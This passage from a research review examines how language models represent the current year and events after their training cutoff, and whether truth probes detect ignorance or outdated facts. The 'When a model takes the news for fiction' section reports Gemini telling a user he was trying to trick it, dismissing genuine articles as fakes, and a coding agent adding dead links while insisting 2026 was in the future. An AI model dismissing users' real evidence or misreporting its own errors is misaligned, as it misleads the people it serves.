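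A truth probe could learn this signal by accident. Suppose most true statements in its training set have the form "In 2021 the governor was" and most false ones have the form "In 2024 the governor is". The activations for the two groups then differ for reasons unrelated to who held the office, and training will fit the probe to that difference. Classifiers meant to separate changed facts from unchanged ones have the same problem with the year in the prompt.

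The group found no comparable mechanism for the declared year. They switched off parts of the network, five layers at a time and one token at a time, while the model processed four prompts: "What is the date today?", "What is the current year?", "Date today:" and "Current year:". The parts that mattered differed from prompt to prompt. The first token often had the largest effect, even if it had nothing to do with time. These experiments can't rule out a shared mechanism spread thinly over the network, but they give no reason to expect that the model keeps today's date in a single place.

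### Changing the year

Telling OLMo2-1B the year often changed its declared year to match, but rarely its associative year. Van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. In a version whose tuning had included a system prompt with the year, the declared year matched the target in 94.6% of cases. The associative year matched in only six cases (1.7%) and always fell between 2019 and 2030. In a version without that tuning, the declared year matched in 50.7% of cases and the associative year in 1.4%.

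Those figures describe one small model, and others behave less uniformly.

| Model | Declared year matches the prompt | Associative year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53% |

Neither column rises steadily with size. The largest Qwen model tested uses grammar that fits the date in the prompt about half the time, well above 1.7%, so it isn't safe to assume either that a 70-billion-parameter model's use of "is" would depend on that date or that it wouldn't.

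Fine-tuning moved the associative year further, but mainly in one direction. The group trained eight versions of OLMo2-1B on conversations with all the years shifted, and the declared year landed within a year of the target in every one. For targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058, the associative year moved to 2029, 2040 and 2050. For the four targets from 1988 to 2017, it was 2020 each time, and for 2223 it was 2022. Conversations with altered years can apparently teach a model that more time has passed, within limits, but they can't make it unlearn how people write about 2015. (That explanation is a guess, since eight models are not many.)

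The third method was to edit a small part of the weights directly. An edit aimed at the declared year set it to the target in all eight cases but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at the tense brought the associative year to within six years of every target and matched five exactly, though the group had trained it on different sentences from those in the test. That edit left the declared year at 2022 or 2023. None of the three methods reliably changed both years.

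So in a probe experiment, asking the model for the date is a poor check on whether a date in the prompt has worked. The model may answer "2026" and still process "The governor is" much as it did before. If adding the date doesn't change the probe's score for Wolf, the stored belief may be robust, or the date may never have reached whatever part of the computation interprets "is". Measuring the tense flip under the same system prompt helps a little to distinguish these two explanations.

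### Facts lag behind grammar

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried instead to infer the model's year from its knowledge. They used 18 facts that change regularly, such as the latest Summer Olympics host or the latest German chancellor, each asked in three wordings. They worked out by hand which years each answer fits. For example, "PyeongChang" as the latest host of the Winter Olympics fits 2018 to 2021.

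The two OLMo2 base models gave the answer that was correct at their 2023 cutoff only 4% of the time. They gave an answer that had been correct earlier 81% of the time, and in the other 15% of cases they named someone or something that had never held the title. The tuned versions refused to answer 54% of the questions and made up an answer to 5%.

This is a problem for tests with outdated facts, which assume that the model has stored the answer that was right at the cutoff, because these models often seem to have stored an even older one. An experimenter who takes Olaf Scholz as the stored belief, because he was chancellor in 2023, may be using the wrong answer for a model that would name Angela Merkel. Models with 1 and 7 billion parameters are small, and larger ones presumably do better, but experimenters can only be sure by asking each model for each fact. "Most recent" may also be an unusually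 hard phrase, because old articles call every past winner the most recent one, and the training data contain many more old articles than new ones.

Naming an event instead of its year doesn't work either. The group gave the models 29 openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The models continued each one mostly with past-tense verbs, even for the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. They may have failed to recall the dates, or sentences that begin this way may nearly always describe the past. In either case, a statement about a post-cutoff event needs an explicit year for the model to treat the event as later than its training data.

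Language models may rely partly on specific components to recall dated facts. In 2025 work that the Stanford group cites, Yein Park and colleagues identified attention heads that help models recall time-specific information. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

### When a model takes the news for fiction

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 before its public release. He told the model that the year was 2025, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. When he showed it articles and images from that year, the model called them fakes, argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated, and cited small details in search thumbnails as evidence. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked things up and conceded. In his account, reprinted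 in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, he says he may have had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, so the episode doesn't show how much of the model's disbelief came from training.

Similar complaints continued in 2026. On Google's developer forum, raoul wrote in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)* that a model shown a picture of a log with a 2026 date treated the date as a bug. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another user reported that a coding agent had added dead links to a website and then explained that 2026 was in the future. Futurism found that Google's AI Overviews denied that 2027 was next year, on the grounds that "the current year is 2025 (as of early 2026)", and that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 made the same denial before correcting itself in the same reply.

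A model can act as if the current date is earlier than its training cutoff. The programmer Simon Willison, whom van Adrichem and colleagues cite, reported in September 2025 that Google's image model Nano Banana treated December 2024 as the future, though its documented cutoff was June 2025.

Models can also mishandle later news when a user states it as a belief. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, give an example in which a user states a belief about the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and GPT-4o fails to acknowledge that the user holds it. The prize was awarded a year after GPT-4o's stated cutoff, but the model didn't need to know about the prize to acknowledge a belief the user had just stated.

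The same group later tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user wrote "I believe that". They tended to correct the fact instead. With "Mary believes that", accuracy dropped by only 1.6%. The benchmark covers true and false beliefs in general, so it doesn't show how often a cutoff causes the mistake. But it suggests that "I believe Josh Shapiro is governor" is a bad test sentence. The model may respond to the claim about Shapiro, the claim about the speaker, or both, and it would be hard to tell which from the probe's score.

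### Tracing the disbelief to fine-tuning

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) investigates why Gemini doubts the date. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on prompts paired with responses, often written by another model called the teacher. The researchers gave models 800 requests to summarize documents from 2026 and had a second model judge how often the replies expressed doubt that it really was 2026. They also counted doubt in the model's written reasoning, even if the final summary looked normal.

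The team started from Gemini 3 Flash as it was before fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show the problem. Each run used the same prompts with different responses. The trained model doubted the date when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were Olmo's original ones, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Runs with responses by Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 confirmed that the result depends on the teacher, the model that wrote the responses. In general, the more a teacher doubted the date, the more its student did, though students doubted it less than their teachers.

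The team singled out the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for only these prompts, and Olmo's for the rest, was enough to produce the doubt. Doing the reverse removed it. Deleting the 734 prompts from the Gemini set, however, had almost no effect. The team thinks the doubt comes most strongly from responses about dates but also fits the rest of Gemini's character, so the model still adopts it when it has no examples to the contrary. This explanation is tentative, and the team calls its posts informal updates.

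Google DeepMind's companion post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pre-training and fine-tuning together, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. It warns against applying this to other model families.

Some newer models still doubt the date. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so strongly enough to pass the trait on to models it was used to teach. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on Google's open models Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and found that they doubted the date too, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. This thin evidence suggests that the trait is not unique to Gemini. Because the choice of teacher can add or remove the trait, neither a model's age nor its cutoff predicts whether it will treat a document from 2026 as genuine.

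Two chat models built on the same base model can process the same news report differently, which can affect probe results. If a probe gives a low score to the sentence "Governor Shapiro signed the budget" in a report from 2026, the model may represent that sentence as false, or it may represent the whole report as invented. Comparing the base model with the tuned one would show whether fine-tuning caused the low score.

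### Holding a model to a past date

Some experimenters want a model that behaves as if it knew nothing of events after, say, 2019. FinDendro's results suggested that telling a model to assume a past date changes what it claims to know far more than what it can answer. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to make such instructions work better.

They added two short steps before the answer, in which the model restates its pretended cutoff and recalls a relevant fact from before that date, together with the year. They tested these steps on questions from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, among others. They kept only factual and counterfactual questions that every model answered correctly without a pretended cutoff, so a failure meant that later knowledge had influenced the answer.

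With a plain instruction, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded on 68% of the direct factual questions but only 39% of the indirect ones, where the later event matters but isn't mentioned. An indirect question might be whether the Tokyo Olympics will open in July 2020, when the model has been told to pretend its cutoff is in 2019. The two extra steps raised the figures to 80% and 59%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered success rates. On the indirect questions, it cut GPT-4o's rate from about half to a quarter, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the events the model was supposed to ignore.

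Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events that the model could date correctly, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. They asked the model whether an event of that name had ever occurred, with the pretended cutoff set zero to nine years before the event. The plain instruction worked 67% of the time when the cutoff was the year of the event and 75% of the time when it was nine years earlier. Using both steps worked around 90% of the time for every cutoff.

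The right answer in all ten of these conditions is "No", so a model that denied every event would get a perfect score. The test also measures only the answer. A model may well use its knowledge that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 to reply correctly that it has not happened yet, and that knowledge could remain visible in the activations. A past date in the prompt therefore can't replace a real cutoff for studying ignorance. It could serve as a control, because a probe that tracks stored belief should still score the battle as real while the model denies it.

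### What a tester has to fix or vary

Testers may include a date in the prompt without meaning to. Llama-3's standard system prompt contains the current date, so putting a statement in chat format may add a year to the prompt. The simplest precaution is for testers to write their own system prompt and run each item once with no date, once with a year well inside the training data, and once with the year of the test.

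Tense and year should vary independently of truth. For every true statement with "was" and a past year, the dataset needs a false one with the same verb and year, and likewise for "is". Otherwise the probe can use the direction that controls tense instead of one that represents truth.

Researchers have less control over whether the model takes the text as real. They can present the same sentence on its own, in a dated news report and in a passage labeled as a novel, and see whether the score changes. It also helps to ask the model afterwards whether the report is genuine, and to read its reasoning where that is available. Neither check is conclusive, because a model may have doubts that it doesn't write down.

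Three dates, two tenses and three kinds of text give 18 versions of each statement. The raw scores will probably vary between versions for reasons unrelated to belief, so it is better to compare names within a version. For example, without a date, the probe's total before the sigmoid might be 2.0 for Tom Wolf and −1.0 for Doug Mastriano, the candidate who never became governor. If adding "The current year is 2026" lowers these totals to 1.0 and −2.0, the gap is still 3.0, and the date has shifted both equally. If Wolf falls to 0 while Mastriano stays at −1.0, the date has changed how the model treats Wolf in particular. The model may now be accounting for a possible change of governor, or it may have inferred that Wolf's second term must be over.

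## Do probes report ignorance about events the model cannot know?

A truth probe returns a score for any statement, including one about an election held after the model's training cutoff. If the model has no belief about the result, the score might be close to 0.5, or it might change with irrelevant details. The ignorance could also appear as a separate signal that an ordinary truth probe doesn't measure. Most research has looked for a separate signal, but mainly with invented names, which differ from real later events in important ways.

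### Why a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret

A good probe might return 0.5 because the model has as much support for the statement as for its negation. But a probe that has learned nothing, with every weight at zero, also returns 0.5 for every statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that the score alone can't distinguish an uncertain model from a weak probe.

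Testing the probe on known facts of the same kind helps. Suppose it gives 0.95 to the winners of elections before the cutoff, 0.05 to the losers, and 0.5 to both candidates in a later election. The probe clearly works on elections, so the 0.5 is unlikely to be due to a weak probe.

Scores between 0.5 and 1 are also hard to interpret, because the sigmoid's outputs look like probabilities but may not be. Doubling a probe's weights and constant raises a score of 0.6 to 0.69, although it doesn't change which statements the probe classifies as true. Researchers can calibrate the scores, adjusting them so that, for example, about 70% of statements that score 0.7 are true. However, a calibration based on facts the model knows may not hold for facts it doesn't.

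A more basic problem is that a model's ignorance doesn't have to produce a score near 0.5. Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers, with true statements near (2, 0) and false ones near (−2, 0). A probe trained on these statements uses only the first number. If statements about unknown events lie near (1.5, 5), the probe gives them a score of sigmoid(1.5) = 0.82, which looks like a fairly confident "true". The second number would easily separate these statements from the rest, but the probe doesn't use it because it didn't help distinguish true from false statements in training.

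An unstable score isn't clear evidence of ignorance either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give an example of a false statement about a city inside a longer text. A two-way probe scored it 0.39 at the full stop, which counted as false, and 0.95 at the question mark that ended the text. The model's belief about the city presumably didn't change between those two points, so the probe is probably at fault.

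### True, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, whose paper the EMNLP conference accepted in 2026, define ignorance by how much support a statement has in what the model learned. Let φ be the statement, ¬φ its negation and K the model's internal knowledge. With two thresholds ζ and ξ, the statement is

true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ,

false for the model if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ,

neither if P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ.

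Suppose both thresholds are 0.8 and a model's training data suggest that the governor has a 60% chance of re-election. The support is then 0.6 for "the governor won" and 0.4 for its negation. Both values are below 0.8, so the statement is neither. The definition also allows the two values to add up to less than 1. For instance, a claim about a town the model has never come across might have almost no support either way.

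The definition therefore covers two kinds of ignorance. The model has some evidence about the election, but not enough, and it has none about the unknown town. Post-cutoff events are usually of the first kind, while the experiments used the second. Under this definition, a later event can count as true if it was predictable enough, even though the model can't know that it happened.

### How the three-way probe works

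Training a probe on "neither" requires statements the model can't have learned. Developers rarely publish their training data, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names. They counted how often groups of letters follow one another in real city names and used the counts to generate 500 new ones. They removed any they found in a geographical database or with a Google search, which left 219. The resulting statements include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

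They did the same for drugs and diseases, and for English nouns. The city dataset has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 with invented names. About half the statements in each group contain "not". A statement and its negation go into the same part of the data, so the probe can't train on one and be tested on the other.

Most truth probes use the activations at the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead use multiple-instance learning to learn which tokens are informative. This method treats each statement as a bag containing the activations at all its tokens, with one label for the whole bag. They trained three probes, called is-true, is-false and is-neither, each of which separates one class from the other two.

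1. Each true statement is a positive bag, and all others are negative bags. Every token in a negative bag counts as negative, while a positive bag should contain at least one positive token, though nobody says which. A linear classifier pushes the scores in negative bags below −1. In a positive bag of n tokens, it pushes the average score up to at least (2 − n)/n, which is the average if one token scores 1 and the rest score −1. For eight tokens, this is −0.75.
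2. The tokens in positive bags that this classifier scores highest get a positive label, provided they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens get a negative label.
3. An ordinary linear classifier then trains on the individual tokens with their new labels.

A last step rescales the outputs of the three probes to totals z and turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

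p(class) = exp(z for that class) / sum of exp(z) over the three classes.

If the totals for true, false and neither are 2, 0 and 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then use conformal prediction to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a verdict. For each possible label they calculate how badly it fits:

misfit = (1 − (probability of the label − highest probability among the other labels)) / 2.

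In the example, the misfit is 0.29 for "true", 0.71 for "neither" and 0.79 for "false". The method compares each misfit with those of the correct labels in a separate set of calibration statements, and keeps a label if more than 10% of the calibration misfits are at least as large as its own. If 30% of them are at least 0.29 but only 4% are at least 0.71, only "true" is left, and it becomes the verdict. If no label or more than one label is left, the probe abstains. Abstaining differs from the verdict "neither", which requires "neither" to be the only label left.

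The remaining labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, as long as the test statements come from the same mix as the calibration statements. This guarantee doesn't extend to post-cutoff events if the calibration set has only cities and invented towns. The "correct" label is the one the experimenters assigned, which may differ from what the model knows.

### Results on 16 models

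Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters each. They compared their method with three kinds of two-way probe trained only on true and false statements. They added conformal prediction to these probes so that they could abstain, and counted every abstention as "neither".

The two-way probes often confidently classified statements about invented places as true or false. For example, a probe based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements separated such statements well in Llama-3-8B, but it also classified most statements about invented cities as either true or false. This is expected from the example with two numbers, because a probe can work well on familiar statements and give misleading scores to unfamiliar ones.

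The three-way probe did much better. The table shows its Matthews correlation coefficient, averaged over the 16 models. The coefficient is 1 if every classification is correct and about 0 for random guesses.

| Training statements | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Word definitions | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

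The scores on new subjects are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer worked best for each model and pair of datasets, but they are still far above chance. The is-true and is-false probes found directions that weren't exact opposites, so a low score for "true" is not the same as a high score for "false".

These results show that a linear probe can distinguish activations for invented names from those for real ones. The two-way probes were trained without statements containing invented names, so the comparison partly measured the effect of including such names in training. The success on new subjects also doesn't show that the third signal represents missing knowledge. The "neither" statements had invented names in all three datasets, so a probe that detects odd names would transfer from cities to medicines just as well.

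Real but obscure facts would be a better test, and the data contain some. One statement, labeled "true", is that PR-104, a little-known drug, is indicated for the treatment of tumors. A 3-billion-parameter model may know nothing about PR-104, in which case "neither" would correctly describe its knowledge, but the scoring would count "neither" as a mistake. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge the general problem, using the example of a model that may never have encountered the city of Bissau.

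They also moved the activations along several probes' directions to see whether this changed how likely the model was to complete a statement correctly. The is-true direction had the largest effect. They used the truth directions and not the is-neither one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model uses the third signal.

### Invented towns and familiar candidates

"Staakess" is a string that probably never appeared in the model's training data, whereas a post-cutoff event usually involves people and places that appeared there often. In the statement "Josh Shapiro won Pennsylvania's 2026 election for governor", only the connection between the familiar words is new, so a probe that detects unfamiliar names would not flag it.

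Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe their invented names as substitutes for content the model couldn't have learned, and say these substitutes need further validation. For future work, they suggest using facts from after the training cutoff. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), a benchmark of models' written answers, already treats invented entities, post-cutoff events and obscure facts as separate reasons a model can't answer.

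There is good evidence that models have an internal signal for familiar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues looked for it in Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active mostly on names the model recognized, and others mostly on names it didn't. The features that best separated recognized from unrecognized names across different types of entity, such as songs, were in the middle layers.

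Ferrando and colleagues could also make a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it didn't, by changing its activations along these directions. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the signal affects the answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes similar features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining to answer is the default and recognizing a name suppresses that default.

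If recognizing a name suppresses refusals, a model may be especially likely to confabulate about a familiar candidate. The model recognizes Shapiro, so the signal for unknown entities stays low even though it has no information about the 2026 result. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that models' internal states mainly reflect whether they recall knowledge, not whether their answers are true.

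*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which adapts the entity features to make models forget things, uses an invented but ordinary-looking name, "Jaime Vasquez", for an unknown person. This avoids the odd spelling of "Staakess", but it is still an unknown name rather than an unknown fact about a known person.

### The stability of truth judgments

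*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) partly separates familiarity from real-world truth by adding statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." The paper labels this statement "neither" because the city isn't real, but a model can know the city well from *SpongeBob SquarePants*. So a "neither" label in these datasets doesn't always mean that the model is ignorant.

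They relabeled either the fictional or the invented statements as true, retrained a probe, and measured the share of real true statements that the probe stopped classifying as true. Across 21 models, the median share was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. They also put 100 of the fictional or invented statements in a prompt before asking the model about real ones. After statements about invented cities, the models stopped calling about half of the true statements true, compared with 17 to 27% after statements about fictional ones.

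The two experiments differ too much to show that the models' beliefs stay stable while their answers change. Relabeling changes the probe but not the activations. Its small effect suggests that statements about invented cities lie far enough from true statements for a probe to accept both without moving its boundary much. The prompts change what the model processes. Testing whether they also change its stored beliefs would require applying a fixed probe to the activations after each prompt.

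In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used the three-way probe on 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They interpret "neither" as suspended belief and ask how well a belief holds up when the model considers other claims. For a belief P, they use the probe to score sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is any other statement the probe doesn't classify as false. The stability of P is the share of these sentences in which the score for "true" stays above a threshold. Typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicines.

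A stability score provides information that an ordinary probe score does not, since the probe score explained less than half of the variation in stability between statements. Dies and colleagues also paired beliefs with similar probe scores and had a simulated user challenge the model's answers. The model's confidence moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, so the evidence for any single model is weak.

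This could help with events after the training cutoff when two statements have the same score. For example, "Shapiro won in 2022" might keep its score after most additions, while "Shapiro won in 2026" might lose it when the sentence begins "Given that the governor was unpopular". That would suggest that the second score rests on a guess. However, the study didn't include post-cutoff events, and a confidently held outdated belief might also be stable.

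### A test with questions about later events

The nearest thing to a direct test is *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026). Kazei built a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, with 488 about events after the cutoff, 143 about well-known earlier facts and 153 about obscure earlier facts. The obscure questions are important because without them, nearly all the facts the model doesn't know would be from after the cutoff.

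Kazei's probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model writes anything. In Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, a probe trained to separate post-cutoff questions from earlier ones was correct 98.2% of the time. But a classifier given only the wording of the questions was correct 94 to 95% of the time, and nearly every post-cutoff question names a year. Kazei therefore treats the result as a check on the questions, not as evidence about the model's knowledge.

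The model's answers also depended more on the date of the event than on what the model knew. It refused 147 questions, all about events after the cutoff. It refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. A signal for missing knowledge should have been active on many of these earlier questions too.

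The probes were better at predicting what the model would do. On the post-cutoff questions that Qwen didn't answer correctly, a probe's accuracy in telling upcoming refusals from confabulations was 9.6 percentage points higher than that of the best classifier using the question alone. Over the whole question set, the advantage was 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B it was only 2.2 points, within the normal variation between test runs. Llama refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, which left few confabulations to compare.

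When Kazei mapped Qwen's refusal direction to tokens, the ten highest-scoring ones were all versions of "as". The model nearly always begins a refusal with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe seems to detect that the model is about to begin this way. Pushing the activations in this direction could make all 30 tested wrong answers open like refusals, but only 30% became complete refusals. In the others, the model started with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer.

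Pushing the other way, to suppress refusals, is more informative about ignorance. If the model had known the answers to the questions it refused, this should have brought them out. At the strongest push, 77% of the refusals turned into wrong answers, while 93% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. This suggests that the model usually refused questions it couldn't answer, although the test used only 30 questions of each kind.

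Kazei found no comparable marker for confabulation. He searched 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder and found only features related to topic, phrasing and answer format. In this small model, inventing an answer about an event after its training cutoff looks much like an ordinary attempt to answer. A marker could still exist, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations.

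Probes may detect ignorance more clearly in other models. On PopQA, a set of ordinary factual questions, a probe of Llama 3.2 3B was 24.9 points better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly than a predictor that used only the question. The advantage was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't seem to explain the difference. Kazei points out that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions they tend to get confidently wrong, and found no equivalent step in the reports on Qwen3 or Gemma. PopQA's questions aren't about events after the training cutoff, so it's uncertain whether Llama's signal would work for those.

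Qwen got 95 of the 488 post-cutoff questions right, possibly because of good guesses, leaked knowledge or grading errors. Kazei had not verified the reference answers for 400 of these questions, and Qwen graded its own answers, though a second model with web search mostly agreed with the grades. Wrong reference answers could affect which replies count as correct, but they can't cause a refusal to be counted as a confabulation.

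### What is still untested

Kazei's probes predict what will happen to an answer, not whether a statement is true. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a three-way truth probe to true and false statements about real post-cutoff events, so it is unknown whether such a probe would classify them as "neither".

The answer depends on what the third signal responds to. The table gives predictions, not results, for when the is-neither probe should give a high score under each of three explanations, for a model like Qwen3-1.7B.

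| Statement | It detects unfamiliar names | It detects missing facts | It detects late years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Staakess is located in Marbate | high | high | low |
| Rod Steiger won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards | low | high | low |
| Josh Shapiro won Pennsylvania's 2026 election for governor | low | high | high |
| In 2026 Tripoli is a city in Libya | low | low | high |

The results for invented names rule out a probe that detects only late years, but they fit the other two explanations equally well. Qwen's refusals fit the last column best, since it refused only questions about later events and answered the obscure ones wrongly. In the Rod Steiger example, the confident wrong answer may come from a false belief rather than a missing one. Asking the question in several ways would help distinguish the two, since a model that names a different actor each time probably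 has no settled belief.

Training a probe on invented names and applying it unchanged to the other three kinds of statement could separate these explanations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses this design for questions that leave out necessary information, training a probe on one subject and testing it on another without adjustment. For elections, the test would also need a matching statement about the losing candidate. If the model has no information about the result, the probe should label both statements "neither". If it labels only the favorite's victory true, it may be detecting the model's forecast.

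## Do probes accept an outdated fact, or can they tell that it has expired?

A model with no belief about a 2026 election may still have a firm belief about who held the office at its training cutoff. If a truth probe follows stored belief, it should still score the claim that this person holds the office as true after they have left. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. The closest large study, a May 2026 paper by Elbadry and colleagues, tests whether a classifier can be trained to detect from a model's activations that a fact has changed since the cutoff. They report that this drift probe reaches an AUROC of up to 0.95, while probes and scores designed to detect errors or doubt perform close to chance.

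The activations can't contain news from after training, so the drift probe must use something that correlates with change and that a model could have learned by its cutoff.

### Five kinds of answer

The team took 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations, and owners from Wikidata, a public database that records when people started and left their positions. They turned these into 3,511 questions, each about a specific year between 2010 and 2026, and used the database as it stood on April 27, 2026 as the answer key. Six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered every question. Their training cutoffs range from September 2022 for Llama-2 to June 2024 for Qwen-2.5 and two Gemma-2 models.

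A program then compared each answer with the list of past and present holders and assigned it to one of five states. The examples are from Llama-2.

| State | Changed since the cutoff? | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
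| Stale-recall | Yes | Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

The names "stale-recall" and "obsolete-current" are easy to misread. Wolf was in office at Llama-2's cutoff, so his name is an outdated fact in the usual sense. Thomas Tuchel had left Paris before the cutoff, so "Tuchel" was already wrong by then, and the model may also have learned his successor's name. Much of the paper's analysis concerns answers like "Tuchel", so it is less informative about beliefs that were correct at the cutoff.

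The models also didn't know most of the answers. Llama-2 gave 279 correct answers about unchanged facts, and the best model, Gemma-2-9B, gave 763. Across all six models, the three states for changed facts contain 2,989 answers. About 72% are confabulations, 15% name someone who had left before the cutoff, and only 13% name the person who held the position at the cutoff. Qwen gave just 19 answers of this last kind. So most of the drift probe's "changed" examples are positions whose holder the model couldn't name, and it's odd to say a belief has expired if the model never had it.

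### Why scores for doubt and error miss the change

One common sign of doubt is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and log n if n tokens share it equally. Elbadry and colleagues report a mean entropy of 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to an even choice among about 3, 7 and 19 tokens, respectively.

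The model looks more confident when it recalls a stale fact than when it invents an answer, and often as confident as when it answers correctly. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale recalls. In 31% of cases, the model was more confident than in its median correct answer. Sampling several answers doesn't help much either, because a model that has memorized "Tuchel" will produce "Tuchel" every time.

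The team tested eleven existing methods of scoring doubt or error on questions about years after the cutoff. The methods detected changed facts with average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57. Token entropy and Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe both scored 0.53, and contrast-consistent search scored 0.54. The highest score, 0.57, came from a probe trained to predict how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning.

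It's tempting to conclude that truth probes accept outdated answers. But the comparison is between changed and unchanged facts, and the models were wrong about most of both. Suppose that a detector always knew whether an answer was correct, and that we took a low score as a sign of change. All the answers about changed facts in the table's three states are wrong. If a share c of the answers about unchanged facts is correct, the detector ranks a changed fact below an unchanged one in that share of pairs, and ties in the rest, so

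AUROC = c × 1 + (1 − c) × 1/2 = 1/2 + c/2.

The paper doesn't include this calculation, but its counts supply c. The share is 8% for Qwen and 24% for Gemma-2-9B, with the other models in between. An infallible correctness detector would therefore score between 0.54 and 0.62, or 0.58 on average, which is barely above the best real method. (The counts cover all years, while the published scores use only years after the cutoff, so the real limit may be somewhat different.)

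The near-chance results show that none of these scores is good at detecting changed facts in these models, but they provide very little evidence about whether a truth probe accepts "Wolf". Outdated names are such a small part of the data that a probe could give all of them 0.9, or all of them 0.1, and still end up near 0.5 here. To find out, one would need to compare the scores for the 396 answers that name the holder at the cutoff with the scores for correct and invented answers, and the paper doesn't report them.

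### A probe trained on change itself

The drift probe is a linear classifier with the same form as a truth probe. It reads the activations at the first meaningful token of the model's answer. A question is labeled "changed" if the correct answer for the year in question is someone who took over after the cutoff. All questions about a given fact go into either the training data or the test data, so the probe can't do well on the test data by memorizing that a particular club has a new coach.

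The year in the question is a serious confound. Only questions about years after the cutoff can have answers that changed after it, so a probe trained on all the questions can do well just by telling 2025 from 2015. Elbadry and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment using only questions about years after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, later years only |
|---|---|---|---|
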